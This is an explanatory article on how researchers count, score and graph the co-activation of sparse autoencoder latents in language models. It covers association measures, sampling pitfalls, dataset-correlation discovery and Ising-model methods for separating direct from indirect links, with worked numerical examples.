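# Co-activation statistics and graphs of sparse autoencoder latents

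## What it means for latents to fire together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. Its units are called latents. Most latents are inactive on any given piece of text, and an active latent ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as French prose, a legal citation or the colour red.

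Researchers usually interpret latents one at a time, but those who study co-activation look at which latents are active together. They count how often this happens across a large body of text and draw the strong pairings as a graph. Groups of latents appear in these graphs, and their origin is open to dispute. A group may show that the language model builds a concept from reusable parts. It may also come from the training of the SAE, from ambiguous text, or from topics that often appear in the same document.

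### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, the list has 768 numbers. The vector depends on both the token and the text before it, so the vector at "circle" in "a red circle" can contain information about the colour.

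The individual numbers seldom mean anything on their own. SAE research therefore starts from a conjecture about directions, the linear representation hypothesis. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, list the assumptions behind it: a network computes a variety of features from its input, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, the network represents several features by adding their directions, and only a small share of all features is active at once. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the same idea as

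x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is a strength of zero or more. A variable that the model itself represents in this way is a true feature. For a real language model nobody has a list of the true features, which is why researchers train SAEs to look for them.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A language model plausibly needs many more than 768 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word superposition for a network's use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Such features interfere: when one is active, its vector points slightly along the directions of others, as if they were faintly active too. Interference does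 little harm when features are rare, because two rare features are seldom active together and a non-linear step can remove small residues. Features that are often active together interfere more often.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE has many more latents than the activation vector has numbers. Its two steps are

f = σ(Ex + e)  and  x̂ = Df + b.

The encoding step uses the matrix E to score the activation vector x against one pattern per latent. It then shifts the scores by the vector e and applies the function σ, which sets the low ones to zero. The result, f, is the list of activation strengths. The decoding step scales each active latent's fixed direction, a column of D, by its strength, then adds these together with a constant b to get the reconstruction x̂.

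Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S for using many latents, and λ sets its weight. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out, the two aims pull against each other, since a shorter list of active latents usually gives a worse reconstruction. Three designs are common:

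- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative scores to zero and penalises the sum of the activation strengths.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets scores below it to zero, leaves scores above it unchanged and penalises the number of active latents.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) calls the L1 penalty an imperfect approximation of a count of active latents, because it also pushes every positive activation strength towards zero. The loss in these designs contains no labels or concepts. Training finds whatever directions reconstruct the vectors with few active latents, so a latent may match a true feature, part of one, or a mixture of several.

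### Firing, width and L0

An SAE's latents together form its dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an open-source GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 as a reasonable example. About one in 385 of its latents is active on a typical token. Newer suites offer a range of settings. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's release for its Gemma 3 models, which includes single-layer SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to one million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

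A latent fires when its strength exceeds a threshold chosen by the researcher. Bolik and colleagues use zero, Li and colleagues use 1, and Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in a LessWrong post, use 1.5 for GPT-2 small to reduce noise. Researchers also choose a window, the stretch of text within which two latents must both fire to count as co-active. Clarke and colleagues use a single token. Li and colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens, which can also link latents that fire in the same document but never on the same token.

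Some co-activation is unavoidable. A token with 65 active latents has 65 × 64 / 2 = 2,080 co-firing pairs, whatever the text is about. Co-activation also depends on the SAE's design. In a TopK dictionary with k latents already active, another latent can become active only if one drops out. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token reconstructs everything perfectly but has no useful structure. No latents would co-activate within a token in that SAE, even though the language model would be unchanged.

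### A co-occurrence matrix by hand

Take the six tokens "a red circle near a square" and four invented latents: one for red, one for circles, one for the names of shapes and one for the article "a". Suppose the SAE gives these strengths:

| Token | Red | Circle | Shape | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| red | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| circle | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| near | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
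| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| square | 0.3 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |

At "circle", the decoder adds 1.4 times the red direction, 2.8 times the circle direction and 1.9 times the shape direction. At "square", the red latent is weakly active, perhaps left over from the earlier words.

With a threshold of zero and a window of one token, the co-occurrence matrix records how many tokens each pair shares:

| | Red | Circle | Shape | Article |
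|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Article | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each diagonal entry is the number of tokens on which that latent fires. These entries add up to 8, so L0 is 8/6, or about 1.3. If F is the strength table with every firing replaced by 1, the co-occurrence matrix is FᵀF.

The threshold and the window size both change the counts. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the 0.3 activation, so the red and shape latents share one token instead of two. With the threshold still at zero and a window of three tokens, the text splits into "a red circle" and "near a square". The red and article latents, which never share a token, then co-occur in both windows.

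A raw count also depends on how common each latent is. If two latents fired independently, they would both fire on a share of tokens equal to the product of their separate shares. Red fires on half the tokens and shape on a third, so independence predicts one shared token in six, but the table has two. For red and article, independence also predicts one, but the table has none. Association measures, the formulas that turn counts into scores, build on comparisons like these.

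Six tokens are too few to draw conclusions from. Clarke and colleagues count co-activations over samples of about two million tokens. The 25,000-latent dictionary has about 312 million pairs of latents. If all the latents fired equally often and independently, each pair would fire together on only about seven tokens in a million.

### Why independence matters

None of the four assumptions that Li and colleagues list requires features to fire independently. But interpreting latents one at a time requires a further assumption, that a latent means the same thing whatever else is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this condition independent additivity. The explanation of a set of active latents should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its members, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. They argue that people cannot check hundreds of millions of pairs,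 let alone all larger sets, so a dictionary in which every latent's meaning depended on which others were active would be about as hard to read as the original vectors. Bolik and colleagues similarly expect the latents for "yellow shovel" to be those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow", because being yellow should not make a shovel less of a shovel.

Interpreting latents one at a time requires each to keep the same meaning whichever others fire, but it does not require them to be statistically independent. Latents for salt and pepper could fire together constantly and each still have one fixed meaning. A latent labelled "hot" would fail the condition if it marked temperature beside a weather latent and spiciness beside a food latent, even if both pairings were rare. The linear decoder guarantees that the latents' vectors add, but the labels people attach to those vectors may not. A strong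 co-activation score therefore shows where a latent's label most needs checking against its neighbours, but does not refute one-at-a-time interpretation.

### One unit for a red circle, or two

A network can represent a red circle with a dedicated (or local) code, where a single unit fires only for red circles, or with a compositional code, where a "red" unit and a "circle" unit fire together. Olah (2023) explains this contrast in *Distributed Representations*, using an example of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

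Representing every combination of ten colours and ten shapes takes 100 dedicated units but only 20 compositional ones, and whatever a later layer learns about the "red" unit applies to red squares as well as red circles. The dedicated code is less efficient but more flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, whereas the compositional code activates the same four units (red, blue, circle and square) for that pair as for a blue circle and a red square. A later unit that reads a dedicated code can also respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. Thresholding a weighted sum over a compositional code cannot do this. The sums for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as those for a black triangle and a white circle, because each pair uses the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once.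 The first two sums therefore cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are below it.

Olah also warns that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could detect "red" in the dedicated code by summing over all the red-object units, even though that code has no unit or feature for red.

An SAE may use a different code from the model it describes. Suppose the model represents "red" and "circle" as separate features, A and B. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can add a third latent that fires in place of the other two when both features are present. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate how each option affects L0. With two latents, A and B contribute p(A) + p(B), where p is the probability of being active. With three, they contribute p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B), and the reconstruction is equally good. If each feature is active on 10% of tokens and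 both are active on 4%, the contributions are 0.20 and 0.16. A preference for low L0 therefore favours a dedicated "red circle" latent even when the model represents the two features separately.

Limited width has the opposite effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE may learn "red" and "circle" latents only because it has no latent left for "red circle". The two would then fire together whether or not the model has two separate features.

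### Four explanations of a co-firing group

Suppose the red and circle latents fire together far more often than they would if they were independent. At least four explanations could explain this, and more than one can be true of the same group of latents. Each leads to the same high number in the co-occurrence matrix.

The first is composition, where the model has separate features for colour and shape and represents a red circle by activating both. Evidence for composition would be that each latent keeps its meaning across many different combinations and that removing either one damages outputs that depend on the combination.

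The group may instead be a product of the dictionary. Under a sparsity penalty, an SAE can split a general feature among several specific latents, sometimes with absorption, in which the general latent stays silent where a specific one fires. An SAE with too few latents can merge features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how a latent for one feature can take in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, because the mixture lowers the reconstruction error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains a related case, in which a fixed group of latents jointly spans a continuous range, such as temperature, and can fire together on every value in it, even though the range is a single concept. A group that dissolved or regrouped when researchers trained SAEs with other widths or penalties on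 the same activations would suggest a dictionary effect.

A third reason latents can fire together is that the text is ambiguous. In "They stopped at the bank", a latent for financial institutions and a latent for riversides might both fire at moderate strength because the model still represents both meanings. The model doesn't need a combined concept of a financial riverside for this to happen. It would support this explanation if both latents fired when the preceding words left the meaning of "bank" open, but only one fired when those words made it clear.

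Lastly, the concepts may just appear together in the corpus. Court documents contain case citations and formal dates, so latents for the two will be associated, especially in long windows, even if the model never combines them. Evidence for this would be that the association weakened in a different mix of documents and no output depended on both latents being active. Correlation in the corpus can also hide features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two true features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. One latent could then represent both features at a lower L0, so there would be no co-activation to count.

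## Scoring the association between two latents

Association measures can rank the same pairs of latents very differently, mainly because some latents fire far more often than others. The choice of measure therefore affects which groups appear in a co-activation graph, whether those groups come from composition, the dictionary, ambiguity or the corpus.

### From counts to scores

Suppose latent A fires on the names of shapes and latent B fires on words for circles. In a sample of 1,000,000 tokens, A fires on 10,000, B on 2,000 and both on 1,500. The other counts follow by subtraction:

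| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| A silent | 500 | 989,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the latents fired independently, they would share 1% × 0.2% of the tokens, which is 20. They share 75 times as many.

In the formulas below, N is the number of tokens. A fires on a of them, B fires on b, and both fire on c. In the "unrelated" column, A and B keep the same firing rates but share only 20 tokens, the number expected if they were independent. In the "nested" column, B fires only where A does, so they share 2,000 tokens.

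| Measure | Formula | Shape and circle | Unrelated | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | cN / ab | 75 | 1 | 100 |
| PMI, in bits | log₂(cN / ab) | 6.23 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Normalised PMI | PMI / log₂(N / c) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Jaccard | c / (a + b − c) | 0.143 | 0.002 | 0.200 |
| Dice | 2c / (a + b) | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.333 |
| Overlap coefficient | c / min(a, b) | 0.75 | 0.01 | 1 |
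| P(A given B) | c / b | 0.75 | 0.01 | 1 |
| P(B given A) | c / a | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Phi | (cN − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)) | 0.333 | 0 | 0.445 |
| Simple matching | (N − a − b + 2c) / N | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.992 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio. It is zero for independent latents and rises by one bit each time the ratio doubles. Normalised PMI divides PMI by its largest possible value for a pair with c joint firings. It reaches 1 when neither latent fires without the other and approaches −1 when they never fire together.

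Jaccard is the number of shared tokens divided by the number on which at least one of the two latents fires. Dice divides the shared tokens by the average of the two firing counts. Jaccard and Dice rank pairs in the same order, since Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of zeros and ones. For rare latents that fire together well above chance, phi is close to the geometric mean of the two conditional probabilities, which here is √(0.75 × 0.15), or 0.335.

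Simple matching is the share of tokens on which both latents fire or neither does. It barely separates the shape and circle latents from the unrelated pair, because nearly 99% of the tokens have neither latent active. Two latents that each fired on ten tokens, and never on the same one, would score 0.99998. In a sparse dictionary, the measure mostly reflects how rarely the latents fire. Li and colleagues still compare it with Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi by how well the groups each measure produces match the geometry of the decoder directions.

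*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses another score built from all four cells of the table, normalised mutual information. It takes the logarithm of observed over expected in each cell, averages the logarithms, weighted by the cells' probabilities, and divides by the geometric mean of the two latents' entropies. The shape and circle latents score about 0.21. The score is never negative, so latents that co-activate less often than chance can also get a positive score. A graph that uses it needs a separate check on the direction of each association.

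### General and specific latents

Even a perfectly nested pair scores only 0.2 on Jaccard and 0.445 on phi, because its two latents fire at different rates. When B is the rarer latent, Jaccard cannot exceed b/a, and phi cannot exceed √(b(N − a) / (a(N − b))), which is roughly √(b/a) for rare latents. If a circle latent fired on 100 tokens, and the shape latent fired on all of them, their phi would be only about 0.1. By contrast, two latents that each fired on 2,000 tokens and shared 1,500 would score 0.6 on Jaccard and 0.75 on phi.

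A graph built with either measure therefore favours pairs with similar firing rates. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard partly because a few of their latents are active on very many tokens, and they wanted to give less weight to pairs that co-occur only because one latent fires wherever the other does. This removes uninformative links to very common latents but also weakens links between a general concept and its special cases.

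The overlap coefficient and P(A given B) suit these parent-child pairs better, since both reach 1 when the specific latent B never fires without the general latent A. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two conditional probabilities, so it does not show which latent is the parent. Reporting both probabilities shows that the shape latent is the parent, since 75% of circle tokens activate the shape latent but only 15% of shape tokens activate the circle latent.

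In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a one-way conditional probability to find what they call feature families. They trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, one vector per abstract, so their co-occurrence window is the whole abstract. They divide each pair's co-occurrence count by the firing count of one of the two latents and discard values below 0.1. They then keep the strongest links that form no loops and direct each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one.

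If these families are real hierarchies, the children should fire with the parent more often than with each other. In the smallest astronomy dictionary that O'Neill and colleagues analysed, the median ratio of parent-child to child-child co-occurrence was about 11. In the largest machine-learning dictionary it was only 1.2, so many of its families were closer to groups of topics that appear in the same abstracts.

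A parent may also have several children. If six specific latents each covered a separate 15% of the shape latent's firings, they would together cover 90%, but P(child given parent) would be only 15% for each. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, therefore measure both how often an active parent has at least one active child and how often the parent fires when a given child does. They applied both measures to SAEs trained on image data.

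Grandien and colleagues found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies. In the worked example, the circle latent fires on 500 tokens where the shape latent does not. Some of these could be cases of absorption, where the circle latent also encodes the general meaning "shape". If absorption were complete, the two latents would share no tokens, and every co-occurrence score would miss a true parent-child relation. A low score, like a high one, can therefore be an artifact of the dictionary.

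### Rare latents and small samples

PMI gives its highest scores to rare latents. If two latents always fire together, their PMI is log₂(N/n), where n is the number of tokens on which they fire. In a million tokens, this is 6.64 bits for a pair that fires on 10,000 tokens and 19.93 bits for a pair that fires on one. A single coincidence can therefore score far higher than the 1,500 joint firings of the shape and circle latents.

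Normalising PMI only partly solves this. Suppose two latents each fire on ten of the million tokens and share one. Independence predicts 0.0001 shared tokens, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 10,000 and normalised PMI is 0.67, within a hundredth of the value for shape and circle. Jaccard is only 0.05 and phi only 0.1. A dictionary with 10,000 such latents, all independent, would contain about 50 million pairs of them, and about 5,000 of those pairs would share a token by chance. Nearly all of those 5,000 would appear strongly associated in a list sorted by normalised PMI.

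Jaccard and phi are less sensitive to this kind of accident, but they also give a score of 1 to two latents that each fire once, on the same token. The simplest protection is a minimum count of joint firings. Another is a test against shuffled data, which estimates how high PMI would rise by chance if the latents were not associated. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) computed PMI for pairs of latents from models of gene activity in single cells, using 4,056,351 positions in one model, and kept only pairs whose PMI passed a permutation test at p < 0.001.

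With a sample that large, however, even a weak association can pass a permutation test. Each of the SAEs for that model has 4,608 latents, of which 32 are active at each position. Two latents with average firing rates would both be active at about 196 positions by chance. If that count varied as it does for independent random events, its standard deviation would be about 14, and an excess of roughly a fifth would pass a one-in-a-thousand test. That excess corresponds to a PMI of only about 0.3 bits. A permutation test gives evidence that an association exists, but selecting the strong ones requires a separate minimum score.

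The number of tokens a study needs depends on the rarest latents it includes. In a sample of two million tokens, about the size that Clarke and colleagues use, a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens fires about 20 times. If another latent is active on 15 of those, the estimated conditional probability is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.10. The true uncertainty is probably larger because firings cluster within documents. For example, a single geometry lesson can supply most of the circle tokens in a sample.

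Showing that two latents fire together less often than chance takes far more data. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 would fire together on only one token in ten billion, so a sample would need 50 billion tokens for the expected number of joint firings to reach five. In a smaller sample, a count of zero is almost uninformative, even though it gives a PMI of minus infinity. Tests for co-activation below chance therefore have to account for the expected count.

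### Using activation strengths

Every score so far reduces activation to firing or silence. Pearson correlation uses the strengths instead:

r = cov(f_A, f_B) / (s_A s_B)

where f_A and f_B are the two latents' strengths across all tokens, cov is their covariance and s is a standard deviation. If each latent had one fixed strength whenever it fired, r would equal phi. Varying strengths can change it considerably. Suppose the circle latent always fires at strength 1, while the shape latent fires at 4 on circle tokens and at 2 elsewhere. Then r is 0.56. If the shape latent's two strengths are exchanged, r falls to 0.17, even though the two-by-two table is the same.

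Pearson correlation can detect that a general latent responds more strongly when a specific one is active, which co-occurrence counts miss. With sparse data, however, a few very strong activations can dominate the result. The many tokens on which both latents are zero can also dominate it, and the correlation then depends heavily on when the latents fire, even if their strengths are unrelated on tokens where both fire.

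Grandien and colleagues deal with both problems. They include only inputs on which at least one child is active, and compare the parent's strength with that of its strongest child. They also use Spearman correlation, which replaces the strengths with their ranks, because they expect parent and child to rise together but not necessarily linearly. A negative correlation would suggest what they call soft absorption, where a stronger child gradually suppresses the parent without silencing it.

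O'Neill and colleagues use a simpler strength-weighted table alongside their counts. For each pair of latents, they multiply the two activation strengths on every abstract and add up the products, which gives a strength-based counterpart of a raw co-occurrence count. They don't subtract the averages or divide by the spread, so latents that activate often and strongly get high values whether or not they are related.

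### Thresholds, windows and latents that are always on

Suppose the shape latent is only weakly active on 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens it shares with the circle latent, and a higher firing threshold removes those firings and 4,000 others. The shape latent then fires on 5,000 tokens and shares 500 with the circle latent. P(A given B) falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and Jaccard from 0.143 to 0.077, but PMI falls only from 6.23 to 5.64 bits because the number of shared tokens expected by chance has halved. The second set of scores is better if weak activations are mostly noise, but if they carry part of the meaning, the higher threshold has hidden a real link.

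A fixed threshold also affects latents unequally, since some normally fire more strongly than others. To measure how common each latent is, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets each SAE's threshold at the median of all positive activations, pooled across latents. This adjusts for differences between SAEs, but it discards about half of all firings and could discard nearly every firing of a latent that is usually weak. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) instead gives each latent its own threshold, based on the distribution of its scores across sentences, with safeguards for rare latents.

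The window can matter even more than the threshold. Winnicki and colleagues used the same latents to study a biology textbook by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. They counted a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeded its threshold, and in a longer window if it was present in any of that window's sentences. Lengthening the window can therefore only add to the text in which a latent counts as present.

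The size of the window can change the score greatly. Suppose one latent fires on case citations in court documents and another on formal dates, but they never fire on the same token. With a window of one token, their Jaccard score is zero. In 4,000 blocks of 250 tokens, the citation latent fires in 200, the date latent in 400 and both in 150. If they were independent, we would expect 20 shared blocks, so PMI is 2.91 bits, and Jaccard is 0.33. A pairwise score cannot show that a third latent, for legal text, accounts for the link, although methods such as Ising couplings and LASSO graphs are meant to adjust for other latents.

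Long windows also reduce the sample and limit the scores of common latents. Li and colleagues take at most four 256-token blocks from each of 50,000 documents, so up to 51 million tokens yield at most 200,000 windows. If the shape latent's firings were scattered evenly, it would appear in about 92% of 250-token blocks. Its PMI with any other latent could then not exceed 0.12 bits, because there would be few blocks without it for comparison.

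The same problem arises with single tokens when a latent is almost always on. A latent that fires on 90% of tokens, independently of everything else, would share 1,800 tokens with the circle latent, more than the shape latent does, and the overlap coefficient would be 0.9. PMI and phi would both be zero, and Jaccard would be only 0.002. Researchers who use raw counts or overlap should therefore remove such latents first, or at least compare each score with the score expected under independence.

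Special tokens can create strong associations between latents that are unrelated in ordinary text. Many models place the same marker at the beginning of every text. Because nothing precedes it, the marker produces the same activation vector each time and so activates the same latents. If the million-token sample gains 1,000 of these markers and both latents of the unrelated pair fire on all of them, the pair's Jaccard score rises from 0.002 to 0.079 and its PMI from 0 to 4.95 bits.

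Clarke and colleagues raise the minimum edge score until the largest connected group has no more than 200 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, strong co-occurrence on the beginning-of-text marker forced that minimum very high, so they excluded special tokens from this model's counts. The GPT-2 small SAEs did not need this correction because their developers had removed the marker before training.

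### The cost of storing every pair

A dictionary with m latents has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. At four bytes per count, storing each pair once takes these amounts of memory:

| Width | Pairs | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 134 million | 0.5 GB |
| 65,536 | 2.1 billion | 8.6 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 2,000 GB |

A co-activation matrix for 16,000 latents fits easily on a laptop. One for a million latents is too large to store the same way, but most of its entries would be zero. With 65 latents active per token, a million tokens produce at most 2.08 billion co-firing pairs, so at least 99.5% of the possible pairs never occur. Software can store only the nonzero counts, though it must then store the indices of both latents with each count. This saves less space when the windows are long, because many more latents are active in each window. A passage that activates 1,000 latents adds 499,500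 pairs.

Researchers can also reduce the number of latents before counting pairs. Winnicki and colleagues first compare activity on the biology textbook with activity on a history and a geology textbook. They drop the weakest latents, shortlist 30,000 and screen these again to keep those that represent visible biological concepts. This filtering removes latents for punctuation and general textbook style, but the resulting graph describes only the selected latents, not the whole dictionary. Since the selection favours latents concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, some of the chapter structure in the graph may come from the filter.

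### Finding unexpected correlations in datasets

Measuring association over long windows can be useful for studying the corpus itself. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use normalised PMI to look for odd patterns in collections of text. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record which of 65,536 latents are active anywhere in the document. They then look for pairs of latents that have high normalised PMI but labels with dissimilar meanings. This excludes expected pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", and keeps pairs such as a language and emojis, which may reveal a quirk in how the data was assembled.

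Jiang and colleagues also considered "conditional occurrence", the larger of the two conditional probabilities, also called the overlap coefficient. It is easier to interpret than normalised PMI but does not correct for how common each latent is. In a sample of one million pairs, it produced more high scores than normalised PMI, which made it harder to choose a cut-off. They could also filter out pairs that mostly fired on the same or neighbouring tokens, since these often had poor labels for a single concept or responded to the same rare token.

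To test the method, researchers planted groups of ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. One group combined Croatian with many emojis, another discussed baseball rules in slang, and a third argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. The method recovered all three correlations. A language model that read the documents directly and listed correlations was unreliable, and its answers changed when the documents were shuffled. In a larger test with batches of 1,000 texts, the language model found the Croatian pattern in only one batch out of ten, even when 1% of the texts contained it.

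Normalised PMI gives high scores to rare pairs, which is an advantage in this task. Two latents that appear only in the same ten documents score 1, however large the collection is. But two latents that appear only in one shared document also score 1, so the results need checking. For real datasets, the researchers wrote new labels for the latents in each pair, had a language model judge which documents contained each concept, and recalculated normalised PMI from those judgements. The pairs found with the SAE generally still scored higher than pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model.

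Some of the correlations reflected the sources of the text. In the Pile, a large public text collection, latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software because it includes many Stack Exchange discussions. In a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. These correlations describe the documents, and the model that reads a document need not be the model that wrote it, so the correlations are not evidence that either model builds a concept from the associated parts.

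A correlation in training data can still lead to a testable prediction about a model. Jiang and colleagues compared latents in prompts with latents in responses across 10,000 examples used to train Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts were associated with a latent for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to add the phrase, especially when answering multi-part problems that involved a character, and sometimes when answering coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never added it.

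## Separating direct from indirect association

The case-citation and formal-date latents from the earlier example may be associated only because each tends to fire with a third latent for legal text. Bhalla and colleagues' pairwise Ising model tries to remove such indirect links using data on whether each latent fired. Nodewise LASSO tries to do the same using activation strengths.

### A link that a third latent explains

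Of the 4,000 blocks in that example, the citation latent fired in 200, the date latent in 400 and both in 150. Suppose a legal-text latent fires in 240 blocks. The counts then split as follows:

| Legal-text latent | Both fire | Citation only | Date only | Neither | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 150 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 240 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 220 | 3,540 | 3,760 |

The citation latent fires in 200 of the 240 legal blocks, and the date latent fires in 180. If they were independent within those blocks, they would fire together in 240 × (200/240) × (180/240) = 150 blocks, exactly the count in the table. The citation latent never fires in the remaining blocks. So although the two latents have a high PMI, they are independent given whether the legal-text latent is active.

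Partial correlation measures what remains after this kind of adjustment. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) gives the standard definition: regress each of two variables on all the others, then correlate the residuals. With three latents, C, D and L, this reduces to

r(C, D given L) = (r_CD − r_CL r_DL) / √((1 − r_CL²)(1 − r_DL²)).

Here phi is 0.497 for citations and dates, 0.908 for citations and legal text, and 0.547 for dates and legal text. The product of the last two is also 0.497, so the partial correlation between citations and dates, controlling for legal text, is zero.

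The partial correlations for a whole dictionary come from the precision matrix Ω, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The partial correlation of latents a and b is −Ω_ab / √(Ω_aa Ω_bb). If the latents are jointly Gaussian, Ω_ab is zero exactly when a and b are conditionally independent given the rest. Bhalla and colleagues point out that SAE activations are far from Gaussian. Most are zero, none are negative, and a TopK dictionary also fixes how many can be active. They therefore use a model designed for on/off data.

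### The pairwise Ising model

Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets, and neuroscientists later applied it to groups of neurons recorded together. For a dictionary, let s_i be +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it is silent. The model assigns each complete pattern of firing and silence a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j),

where the second sum runs over every pair once. The number h_i, called a field, accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The number J_ij, called a coupling, is the direct link between i and j. A latent that is active almost everywhere gets a large field and can still have weak couplings, so it doesn't dominate the graph as it would with raw counts.

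The formula implies that the log-odds of latent i firing, given the state of all the others, are

2h_i + 2 Σ J_ij s_j.

Switching latent j from silent to active adds 4J_ij to the log-odds that latent i fires, so a coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. In a model with only the citation and date latents, their odds ratio is (150 × 3,550) / (50 × 250) = 42.6, which gives a coupling of ln(42.6)/4, or 0.94. If the model also includes the legal-text latent, the coupling depends on the odds ratio within legal blocks, which is (150 × 10) / (50 × 30) = 1, so the coupling is zero.

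Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern, of which even 512 latents have 2⁵¹². Bhalla and colleagues use an approximation called pseudo-likelihood, which scores how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, fits a similar model as one logistic regression per unit. The full procedure in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic test has five steps:

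1. Record each latent as firing or silent on every input.
2. Adjust the fields and couplings to maximise the pseudo-likelihood, with a penalty on the couplings.
3. Choose the strength of the penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a better fit against the number of couplings it needs.
4. Take the absolute values of the couplings and search them for communities with the Louvain algorithm. Absolute values matter because latents that cover different parts of one range can exclude each other, which gives negative couplings.
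5. Check that a few dimensions account for most of the variation in each group's activations, as they should if the group represents one low-dimensional concept.

A zero coupling implies conditional independence only if pairwise terms describe the data well enough and every pattern has some chance of occurring. The example above violates the second condition because the citation latent never fires without the legal-text latent. Without a penalty, the coupling between those two would grow indefinitely. The same happens with any specific latent that fires only where its parent does.

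TopK dictionaries violate the condition more thoroughly. If exactly k latents are active on every token, the states of all the other latents determine the state of the last one. For any two latents, if k − 1 of the others are active, exactly one of the two must fire. Every pair is therefore conditionally dependent because of the TopK constraint, regardless of the language model. The penalty probably turns this dependence into many weak negative couplings, but the fitted graph is then an approximation, and a zero coupling does not establish conditional independence.

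### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first applied the method to synthetic data. They defined 48 shapes, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape stands for a concept with a continuous range of values, as a circle might represent the days of the week. They placed every shape at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. To make a data point, they picked four shapes at random, took a random point on each and summed the four points, adding a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these data points, with k between 3 and 25.

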